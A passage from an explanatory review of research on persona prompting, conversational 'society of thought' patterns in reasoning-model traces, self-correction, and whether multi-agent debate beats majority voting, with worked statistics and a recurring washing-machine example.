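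So a change of role alone does not explain that benefit, although each set of principles also came with a matching personality. The evaluator was not reliably better either. Its scepticism raised truthfulness by 6.12% but lowered performance on a bias test by 6.10%, because models abandoned conclusions that the text supported and gave neutral answers instead. In the washing machine example, an engineer told to doubt everything might call the evidence inconclusive even after someone had checked the bearings.

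### Tasks for which a role still helps

Roles have clearer effects on advice, style and format than on factual accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With a role chosen to suit each question, the average rating for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and the overall average barely changed.

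Roles slightly raised scores when people wanted advice, such as about chest pain (4.40 with roles, 4.38 without), and lowered them when people wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44). The gains were largest in medicine and psychology, where caution and professional framing are useful. The differences are small, and the answers with roles were longer, which may have raised the scores the rating model gave them.

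Ji and colleagues adjusted for length and found that answers with a role still showed more expert depth and gave more complete procedures on average across the eight models. The effect again varied among models. The role raised the depth score by 10.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but left it almost unchanged for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In one case, a user asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer added suitable statistical techniques and a warning that the standard treatment with large amounts of fluid could cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain. The warning belongs to medicine, not data science, so the role may have prompted greater thoroughness more than a data scientist's point of view.

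Personas can also strengthen behaviour that a model has learned from instruction training. In tests by Hu, Rostami and Thomason, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas raised scores for extracting information from text by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered coding scores by the same amount.

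Despite these benefits, assigning a role makes models less likely to follow rules about the exact form of an answer. Ji and colleagues added rules that software could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Assigning a role lowered the share of responses that followed all the rules by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, and differences in length did not explain the drop.

Unsupported details were a smaller problem. Most models included slightly more of them when given a role, mainly because they wrote more. The researchers read 321 such failures from the largest Qwen model, and the most common was a statistic with no source. A simulated repair engineer might likewise quote a failure rate for nine-year-old drum bearings, which someone would need to check before counting it as a reason.

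## Dialogue that appears in trained reasoning models

In the methods so far, several viewpoints appear because researchers prompt for them or run several copies of a model. Reasoning models often produce similar text without being instructed to. A trace may contain one approach, then an objection such as "Wait, that can't be right", then another approach, as if a second person had interrupted. Kim and colleagues call this simulated exchange among several perspectives a "society of thought". They argue that it partly explains why reasoning models do so well, and they cite Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process.

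Kim and colleagues go further than Betz by claiming that the simulated exchange improves the answers. They looked for evidence in the wording of the traces, the variety of perspectives, the model's activations and the effects of training.

### How often the traces read like conversation

The researchers had six models solve 8,262 problems, mostly in maths, science and logic. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models. The other four are instruction-tuned models, which were trained to follow requests but not to reason at length, and the researchers prompted them to reason in writing too. DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B shares one with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

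Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four "conversational behaviours" in every trace. Reasoning models write longer traces, which have more room for any behaviour, so the researchers used a regression that adjusts for length:

Y = β × (reasoning model) + γ × log(length) + problem effect + error

Y is 1 if a trace shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. The problem effect limits the comparison to models working on the same problem. β is the difference between the two models' rates at equal length, and the table gives it in percentage points.

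| Behaviour | What the rater counts, for example | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Let's try X", then the result | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right" | not listed | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if" | +19.1 | +34.4 |

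Kim and colleagues don't list conflict among the significant differences between the two DeepSeek models, although conflict is central to debate. The behaviours were rare in instruction-tuned models of every size, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

The rater also looked for roles that people take in small groups, such as asking for an opinion or expressing disagreement. In outputs of equal length, DeepSeek-R1 was 19 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask for something and 16 percentage points more likely to disagree or show tension. The instruction-tuned models mostly gave information and opinions without asking for any.

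Gemini's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, scoring from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflicts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The adjustment for length is less certain. It assumes that every doubling of length adds the same amount to the chance of a behaviour, and if the two kinds of model seldom write traces of similar length, the result depends heavily on that assumption.

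A bigger problem is that the categories include ordinary solitary reasoning. Someone solving a puzzle alone by trial and error keeps trying things, seeing what happens and changing approach, which these definitions count as question and answer followed by a perspective shift. Suppose the owner of the washing machine writes: "A repair saves £270. Wait, will the bearings last? After nine years, maybe not. So a repair makes sense if they're sound." This could count towards all four behaviours, even though it has only one speaker.

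That objection counts against the word "society" more than against the comparison with deliberation, because one speaker can raise different considerations. Some of the traces do this well. In DeepSeek-R1's trace for rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", a proposal to add "deep-seated" is followed by the objection that the original contains no such idea. The trace also includes the point that "cast" can be less forceful than "flung", and the model chose "hurled". Each objection addresses the actual proposal and changes the wording. DeepSeek-V3's output for the same sentence contains suggestions but no disagreement with any of them.

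The behaviours were also more common on harder problems, whether Gemini rated the difficulty or the researchers counted how many of the instruction-tuned models had failed. Graduate-level science questions produced a lot of conversational text, and simple true-or-false logic expressions produced very little. This fits the earlier evidence that written reasoning matters more when a model can't answer directly. However, Kim and colleagues compared simple averages, and harder problems presumably also lead to longer traces, which could explain some of the difference.

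They use another statistical model to attribute more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy to conversational behaviours and social roles. Part of this effect is indirect, through useful habits such as verification and backtracking. The calculation assumes that nothing else raises both conversation and accuracy, but reinforcement learning could easily do that by teaching a model to solve problems better and, separately, to write "wait" more often. The ratings also describe only the text, not whether it determines the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests that by inserting hints into traces.

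### Counting the speakers

Kim and colleagues next used Gemini to count the perspectives in each trace and assign every part of the text to one of them. Gemini also described each perspective's expertise and completed a ten-item personality questionnaire for it. It found roughly three perspectives per trace in the reasoning models and between one and two in the others. It found seven in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite the sentence about hatred and one in DeepSeek-V3's.

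For example, Gemini divided DeepSeek-R1's trace on a chemistry problem among five such perspectives. The table shows its agreeableness rating for each, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Perspective | What it contributes | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks the synthesis into steps | 4.0 |
| Associative expert | Recalls similar reactions | 4.0 |
| Visualizer | Tries to construct and name the molecules | 3.0 |
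| Critical verifier | Questions earlier assumptions | 1.0 |
| Pragmatist | Considers the answer options and decides | 3.0 |

The diversity of a trait within a trace is the standard deviation of the scores:

P = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

N is the number of perspectives, vᵢ is the score of perspective i and v̄ is the average score. The average in the table is 3.0, and the squared differences from it add up to 6, so P = √(6/5), or about 1.10. A trace with only one perspective always scores zero.

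After adjusting for the number of perspectives, the researchers found more diversity in the reasoning models for every personality trait except conscientiousness. DeepSeek-R1's diversity score was 0.57 higher than DeepSeek-V3's for neuroticism and 0.30 higher for agreeableness, but 0.29 lower for conscientiousness. The researchers note that studies of human teams have found a somewhat similar pattern, in which varied levels of extraversion and neuroticism help a team and varied levels of conscientiousness harm it.

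The researchers checked whether Gemini can tell speakers apart by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the names removed and all the text run together. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It attributed 82% of the tokens to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its descriptions of the speakers' expertise were less accurate, and the diversity of those descriptions correlated at 0.55 with the diversity of the speakers' real biographies.

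All of these debates had at least two speakers, so they can show how well Gemini separates people, but not how often it would find several people in a text written by one. Including diaries or the notes of someone solving a problem alone would have helped. Gemini found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's trace, which is some reassurance that it doesn't find several in every text, but that trace contained no self-correction that might have misled it.

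The personality scores are weaker evidence, since the debates came with no personality data to check them against. The scores may also be partly circular. If Gemini groups the sentences that find fault and labels their author a critical verifier, that author will seem disagreeable, particularly since one item on the questionnaire is "tends to find fault with others". Most of the diversity in agreeableness could then come from sorting the sentences by function.

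The chemistry trace also doesn't contain five separate bodies of knowledge. Its "expertise" consists mostly of problem-solving tasks, such as recalling, calculating and checking. This division of labour is still useful, and the verifier's point that one of the compounds is not aromatic is relevant. But it isn't separate knowledge like that of the former nurse on the jury.

### Steering a feature for surprise

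Ratings of finished traces can't show whether conversational text causes better answers, so Kim and colleagues also intervened while a model was writing. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

The intervention relied on a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks a model's activations down into recognizable parts. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations at each token by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary, which in this case had 32,768 entries. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages where it is active. To steer the model, they add the feature to the activations at every step:

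h′ₜ = hₜ + s × d

Here hₜ is the original list of activations at token t, d is the feature's pattern and s is the strength. A negative strength suppresses the feature.

The researchers looked for features that were active mainly in conversation and near the start of a sentence. They chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise or realization. About 66% of the sampled passages that activated it were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features.

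The test used 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. At a strength of +10, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more frequent, even after adjusting for length. At −10, the behaviours became less frequent and accuracy fell to 23.8%.

One of the puzzles asks for 75 from the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77:

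| Strength | What the model did | Final expression |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Miscopied 52 as a second 54, then went straight to a solution | (46 + 54) / 2 + 77 − 27, which equals 100 |
| 0 | Went straight to a solution, using numbers it did not have | (77 − 46) + (54 / 2.5) + (52 × 1.5) − 3, which equals 127.6 |
| +10 | Tried and rejected many combinations, then checked its solution | (46 + 54) + (52 − 77), which equals 75 |

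With the feature amplified, the model first subtracted 77 from 52, got a negative number, and wrote that this might not help. Much later, it added that −25 to 100 and reached the answer. Returning to the result it had set aside clearly affected the outcome, but the process looks more like a search than an argument between people with different views.

The increase in accuracy could come largely from extra searching. Most attempts at a Countdown puzzle fail, failures are easy to recognize, and a longer trace leaves room for more attempts. The researchers adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours, but they don't describe doing so for accuracy. A control that made the model keep trying without any conversational wording would help separate the effect of extra searching from the effect of dialogue.

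Kim and colleagues also steered 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by only about 4 points on average, so most of the 28-point gain depends on something particular to the surprise feature. Perhaps a word like "Oh!" or "Wait" at the start of a sentence makes a correction likely to follow, while most other features of conversation do little for arithmetic.

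Amplifying the feature added about six instances of verification per trace, and less than one each of backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. In the researchers' statistical model, these four habits account for about 22% of the effect on accuracy. The researchers call the rest a direct effect, which here means any effect that the four counts don't capture. That could include extra attempts as well as dialogue.

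Suppressing the feature, however, lowered the score by only 3.3 points. One might expect a larger drop if conversation contributed much to performance in ordinary traces. But the unsteered trace in the example contains hardly any conversation, so there may have been little to suppress.

Steering also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, even after adjusting for length. This is hard to interpret because the categories are so broad. Another language model labelled 15,436 of the 32,768 features, nearly half, as related to expertise, including some for programming terminology. A trace with more varied wording could score higher without containing more points of view.

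### Dialogue that emerges when only answers are rewarded

To test whether a model will start to write conversationally because it helps, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction tuning, on Countdown puzzles. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, with nothing for conversational wording. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%.

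Questions and answers became more frequent first, then perspective shifts and conflicts. At step 40, the model listed combinations mechanically. By step 120, it was writing "Again no luck" and suggesting that "we" might try negative numbers. Gemini identified two personalities in the later trace, a methodical problem-solver and a more exploratory one, and the researchers interpret "we" as a sign that the two recognize themselves as a group. But mathematicians also write "we" when they work alone, and a small model will have seen a lot of such writing.

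Two details suggest that the conversational wording mainly helps the model search. Perspective shifts peaked at around step 160 and then declined, apparently because the model could reach answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation hardly increased. Kim and colleagues infer that the approaches competed rather than combined, which makes sense for a puzzle where an expression is either right or wrong. Deciding whether to repair a washing machine would mostly require reconciling the reasons for and against.

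The experiment is still good evidence that this style of writing can arise without anyone asking for it. It also counters the suspicion that reasoning models write this way only because they copy conversational examples that companies train them on. It doesn't show whether the conversational wording helped the model improve or was a by-product of learning to try things and check them.

### Learning from dialogue or from monologue

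To test that, the researchers briefly trained models on example solutions before reinforcement learning began. A larger Qwen model had written solutions to 600 Countdown problems in two formats. The dialogues began by describing two, three or four characters, who then took turns and ended with a group consensus. The monologues solved the same problems in one voice. Every solution was correct, so neither group of models had an advantage in the problems or answers they saw.

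| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogue examples | Accuracy after monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | about 18% |

These results are the paper's strongest evidence for dialogue. The Qwen models ended up almost level, so dialogue only made them learn faster, but the Llama model trained on dialogue kept a large lead. The abstract that Kim and colleagues submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, reports the improvement over models with no such examples but not the comparison with monologue, perhaps for brevity.

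The published samples also suggest that the two formats differ in more than the number of speakers. Both samples work on a puzzle with a target of 32. In the dialogue, one character finds that 5 × 4 makes only 20, and another writes "Wait, let me recalculate". The monologue goes directly from 30 − 25 = 5 to 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32, then verifies the result. If this difference is typical, only the dialogue group was trained on examples of continuing after a failed attempt, which reinforcement learning on Countdown would reward. A fairer control would put all the dialogue's failures and corrections in one voice.

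The dialogue sample also fails the test of whether later turns respond to earlier ones. The characters agree on (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, but neither has suggested adding the 3, though the example may be abridged. Still, the researchers kept dialogues because their final answers were correct, which doesn't guarantee that the discussion led to the answer.

In a final experiment, a model that had learned from the Countdown dialogues also improved faster when it was trained to recognize false political headlines. Because it was compared only with a model that had seen no examples, monologues might have helped just as much, perhaps by getting the model used to reasoning in writing before it answers.

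### A society or one mind

After arguing for a society of thought, Kim and colleagues say their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion. They consider the distinction unclear even for humans, given theories such as Bakhtin's.

This caution is reasonable, but it leaves out a simpler possibility. The model may have learned that certain phrases tend to precede useful corrections, without representing any speakers. Descriptions that don't mention speakers fit the same kind of text quite well. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) sorted the steps of maths traces using Bloom's taxonomy, which Sahu and colleagues had used to choose questions for self-talk. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, 33% of the steps applied a procedure,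 24% worked out what something meant and 19% evaluated a result. Text that Gemini would attribute to a critical verifier is classed in this scheme as a step that evaluates.

Most of the models also followed a common order in their traces. They first recalled and interpreted the problem, then carried out procedures, and did most of their evaluating near the end. Across all seven models, evaluation made up 19% of the steps in the traces but only 5% of those in the final responses, which mostly restated facts and calculations.

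Both kinds of description can be accurate. The social one is useful if it predicts something the other doesn't, for example that a correction works better when a different character makes it than when the same words appear in a single voice. None of the experiments in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* isolates that effect. The effect matters more for comparing self-dialogue with a group than for comparing it with private deliberation.

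### Training a model to use characters

If dialogue helps when it appears by itself, training a model to write it openly might help more. Shu, Huang and colleagues tried this in *DialogueReason* (2025), before Kim and colleagues published their results. They prompted QwQ-32B to reason as a conversation among characters in a setting, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

Shu and colleagues start from a view that conflicts with the idea of a society of thought. They treat QwQ-32B as a typical monologue model and complain that its repeated "Wait..." breaks up the reasoning. Kim and colleagues studied the same model and counted similar expressions as conflicts of perspectives. The two groups disagree partly about terms, because Shu's group requires named characters and Kim's requires only a change of view. They also disagree about whether these interruptions help.

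Shu and colleagues tested their model by combining up to ten unrelated questions in a single prompt. The original model, QwQ-32B, sometimes answered only the first question, or jumped between questions without making much progress on any. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for QwQ-32B and then for the dialogue version.

| Questions per prompt | MATH-500 (competition maths) | AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
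|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.6 / 97.1 | 74.4 / 73.1 | 65.9 / 63.1 |
| 5 | 93.9 / 94.8 | 47.7 / 58.8 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| 10 | 89.6 / 91.5 | 26.7 / 37.7 | 45.7 / 52.2 |

On single questions, the dialogue version was slightly worse on all three sets. It did better when there were many questions, and the gap was largest on AIME. An example from a related model, trained in the same way from a base model, suggests why. The model discussed one question in a "Quantum Café", then moved to a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with new characters for the next. Changing the scene seems to have kept the questions apart, much as headings would. This benefit has little to do with disagreement, and a person who asks only one question would not gain from it.

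The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue, because the dialogue version had extra reinforcement learning and the original did not. QwQ-32B might also have done better on ten questions if it had received the same extra training in its usual style. The characters derived from QwQ-32B still tended to speak in monologues. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only maths and science, and that joining questions tests both the variety of the reasoning and its focus, so the result can't show which improved.

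### Self-correction in wrong answers

Doubts and changes of mind are often no more common in traces that reach the right answer than in traces that don't, which is evidence against their being generally useful. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) used software to count several kinds of self-reflective wording in 960 traces of a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia reasoning model attempting competition problems. The wording included words of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm", announcements of a new approach, and statements that something "can't be right".

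When the researchers grouped traces by length and counted each kind of wording per 100 words, words of doubt appeared at about the same rate in right and wrong traces. Contradictions were rare in both, though somewhat more common in the wrong ones. Wrong traces tend to be longer, which inflates their raw counts. "Alternatively", for instance, was more than four times as common in wrong traces before the researchers accounted for length.

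The wrong and right traces differed most clearly in recalculation, where the model derives the same number three times or more. Among the shortest fifth of the traces, the wrong ones had 14.6 such events per 100 words and the right ones had 4.9. In the next fifth, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. The gap disappeared only among the longest traces. In the washing machine example, working out the £270 saving repeatedly might look thorough, but it would never lead the model to consider the bearings.

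Lee and colleagues then trained the model to reflect more usefully with a method called DASH, which scores self-reflection by its effect on the answer, regardless of wording. For example, if a model reaches the correct answer, 12, but continues to doubt itself and finishes with 15, ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes the whole trace. DASH rewards the part that led to 12 and penalizes the part that led from 12 to 15.

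Adding DASH to the same training raised average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 58.1% to 59.5%. The model abandoned approaches 41% less often and expressed doubt 14% less often, but contradicted itself 13% more often. Lee and colleagues interpret the extra contradictions as the model finding and fixing errors. The evidence for this is mixed. Contradictions became more common on three of the four sets, and accuracy rose on two of these but fell on the third, from 50.3% to 47.5%. On the fourth set, contradictions became less common and accuracy rose.

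The order of the steps may be more informative than the wording. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used the sequence of steps to predict whether 9,132 maths traces, half of them wrong, had reached the right answer. Moving from applying a procedure to evaluating the result was associated with right answers, while going back and forth between analysis and evaluation was associated with wrong ones. Greater length had the strongest association with wrong answers.

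These predictions were far from reliable, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for length alone and 0.5 for guessing. Harder problems could also cause both the wavering and the wrong answers, since the researchers balanced right and wrong traces for each model and set of problems but not for each problem. Still, the wavering traces would look most like a lively debate, so a rater who counts shifts and conflicts might score them highly when the model may only be stuck.

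## What a second opinion from the same model adds

A second answer from the same model may well repeat the first one's mistake. This may make it less useful than a second doctor's opinion before an operation, which helps mainly because the second doctor might not make the same mistake. Asking again and comparing the answers still seems sensible when a model keeps rechecking its answer in one trace, because it may only be stuck.

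### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose the owner of the washing machine asks a model how many months the machine will last after a repair. Part of the error is a bias, b, which is the same in every estimate. The model may have learned from repair shops' websites, for instance, which could be too optimistic. The rest is random error from sampling, with variance s². A single estimate has a mean squared error of b² + s². For the average of two estimates whose random errors have a correlation of r, it is:

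b² + s²(1 + r)/2

If the shared bias b is 3 months and the standard deviation s of the random error is 4 months, a single estimate has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. Averaging two estimates lowers this to 17 if their random errors are uncorrelated, to 21 if the correlation r is 0.5, and only to 24.2 if r is 0.9. The shared bias contributes 9 in every case.

Asking many more times doesn't solve the problem. With n estimates, the second term becomes s²[1 + r(n − 1)]/n, which approaches rs² as n grows. At r = 0.5 the total can't fall below 17, so a thousand correlated estimates are about as good as two uncorrelated ones. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of opinions, n/[1 + r(n − 1)], which never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.9, a thousand opinions are equivalent to about 1.1 uncorrelated ones.

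A second estimate with a different bias can do better. If the first is typically 3 months too high and the second 1 month too low, the average is only 1 month too high, and at r = 0.5 its mean squared error is 13 instead of 21. This is the statistical case for asking a model to take another point of view, provided the new one changes the bias.

### A second guess from the same person

Psychologists have tested whether one person can supply a useful second opinion. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports from their results that, among the 255 people who guessed again immediately, averaging each person's two guesses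 reduced the mean squared error from 555 for the first guess alone to 508. Among the 173 who waited, averaging reduced it from 542 to 447.

The second guesses were worse than the first in both groups, so people had probably not looked up the answers. The gain came from averaging, and it was roughly twice as large after three weeks, presumably because people remembered their first guess less well and were less influenced by it. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, and the average was more accurate than the single guesses in both conditions.

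Besides waiting, people can make a second guess more independent by considering possibilities that conflict with the first. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that people often judge badly because they overlook possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased.

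Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, applied this idea to numerical estimates. They asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events, and the first guesses were typically off by about 130 years. Half the students then simply guessed again. Herzog and Hertwig showed the other half their first guesses and told them to assume each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new guess. They also calculated the result of averaging each student's first guess with another student's.

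| Averaged with the first guess | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| A second guess after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The last column helps explain the gains. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, their average is off by 15, which is no better than picking one at random. If the guesses are 110 and 80, the average is off by only 5. Even a poor second guess can help if it errs in the other direction.

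The students who assumed they were wrong also had a different incentive, because only the better of their two guesses counted towards a prize. Herzog and Hertwig gave 50 more students the same incentive without the instructions, and the gain was only 0.7 points. But critics have questioned how much the instructions contributed. People told to doubt themselves change more of their answers, and an average can differ from the first guess only if the second guess does. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) continued to argue that one person can benefit from averaging several estimates. About a quarter of the students in the original experiment became less accurate with the method.

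In a further study, people predicted the results of a Swiss parliamentary election, once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them. The gains were similar. The task is close to asking a model to answer as the owner and then as the engineer. However, the gain depends on averaging the two predictions, which people don't always do. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, studied when people combine their estimates and when they try to pick the better one. A self-dialogue usually ends with one speaker's conclusion, so it may amount to picking one answer, which the formula doesn't cover.

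These techniques have counterparts in prompts. A fresh context removes the first answer more completely than a three-week delay does, and a model can be given the Basel instructions. *DiPT* did something similar by making GPT-4 consider every option, which improved accuracy. But when GPT-3.5 reviewed its own work in *Self-Contrast*, it made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. An instruction to assume the first answer is wrong could make that worse, because a model that abandons a correct answer can't fall back on an average, as a student who overcorrects a date can.

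### When copies and models make the same mistakes

Questions like this need a vote, because "repair" and "replace" can't be averaged. Self-consistency takes a vote among independent answers from one model, which amplifies whichever answer the model favours. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent answers will be right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to 27%.

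With more than two options, it matters how the errors are spread. A model that is right 40% of the time and divides its errors evenly among three wrong options gives each of them 20%, so a large vote will still find the right answer. If all the errors go to one option, that option wins with 60%. Nguyen and colleagues state the general condition. Let β be the probability of a right answer and c the share of wrong answers that go to the most popular wrong option. The vote favours the right answer when:

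β > c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 25% when errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, and 50% when they all go to the same one.

Even different models often make the same error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote discarded a right answer about 14% of the time. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models had equal votes and finding the best model requires testing them all.

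*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar agreement on questions with three wrong options each. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time, while random picks among the wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. Replacing one model with another may therefore add less variety as models improve.

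Some of this agreement comes from flawed questions or answer keys. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but in six of the seven the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Copies of a single model have even more in common. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer hard exam questions and revise their answers without seeing one another's. On average, 82% of the copies gave the most common answer, but that answer was right only 67% of the time, so their agreement was a poor measure of how far to trust them.

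Changing the temperature or the personas may not help much. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested both on 23 fairly small models. Sampling the independent answers at different temperatures changed accuracy by less than half a point. The persona teams, of three members each, ranged from near-duplicates to very different characters, judged by how each model represented their descriptions internally. More varied teams disagreed no more often in their first answers. They were slightly more accurate than the near-duplicates on some tasks, but the near-duplicates scored 4.2 to 7.3 points below teams with no personas on three tasks.

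### Debate compared with a vote at equal cost

In multi-agent debate, copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise. They usually vote at the end, so comparing a debate with a single answer can't show whether the exchange helped or only the vote did. To separate the two, Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three copies to nine independent answers, so that the model wrote nine answers in either case. The table gives average accuracy in per cent across the 23 models.

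| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam knowledge | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the last three tasks, but it had no clear advantage over the vote on any of them and was significantly worse on common sense. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each copy had to process the others' messages. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

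In the same experiments, five models that reason at length filled their context windows, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, and returned empty answers in later rounds. The empty answers made debate look 1.84 points worse than voting in one comparison. When Ferreira and colleagues gave those models more room, the difference shrank to 0.06 points.

Nguyen and colleagues studied this competition for space directly. In their model, everything a copy reads takes up room it could have used to reason:

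g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

Here W is the size of the window, q the length of the question, m the length of a peer's message and c a small fixed overhead (not the error share above). In an invented example, a window of 4,000 tokens with a 200-token question and an overhead of 100 leaves 3,700 tokens for reasoning. In a group of five, each copy also has to fit four 400-token messages from its peers, which leaves 2,100.

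A comparison of debate with voting covered 980 combinations of window size and group size, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of them. On a stricter statistical test, voting was better in 57%, debate was better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference. Most of debate's disadvantage came from small windows. For Qwen2.5-7B on school maths problems, voting led by 42 points at 1,200 tokens and by less than one at 6,000. The results are therefore a strong argument against debate in small windows, but in large ones they suggest only that debate adds little.

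### Reading others compared with revising alone

A debate gives each copy of the model something new to read and a chance to revise its answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, some teams of ten copies debated for three rounds. Others had the same chances to revise, but each copy saw only its own previous answer. In a third group, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. All the teams voted at the end. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

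| Model and problems | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard maths | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard maths | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard maths | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exam questions | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard exam questions | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard exam questions | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

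Debate never did better than revising alone, though it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Surprisingly, reasoning about a different problem was at least as useful as reasoning about the right one in five of the six rows. However, each copy saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, so it may often have read a conclusion without much of the argument for it. That would make it harder to do anything but follow the majority.

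Ministral had the most extreme result on maths, where copies with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses. Qwen's copies did better on maths, correcting 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoning only 6.9% of their right ones.

The title of a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, became a common summary of how models of the time performed without outside feedback. Bertalanič and Fortuna's maths test is weaker evidence against that summary than its results might suggest. Qwen's accuracy rose from 25.6% with one answer to 61.0% with solitary revision, but the second figure comes from a vote among ten copies, so the gain can't all be credited to revision. A single self-dialogue produces only one final answer, so it wouldn't get whatever the vote contributed.

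### Why exchanging answers may not raise the odds

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. In their model, a copy's belief consists of a count for every possible answer, and it gives each answer with a probability that is, on average, proportional to the count. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one to the matching count for each. If a is the count for the right answer, w the count for the wrong ones, and k of the n answers it reads are right, its new belief in the right answer is:

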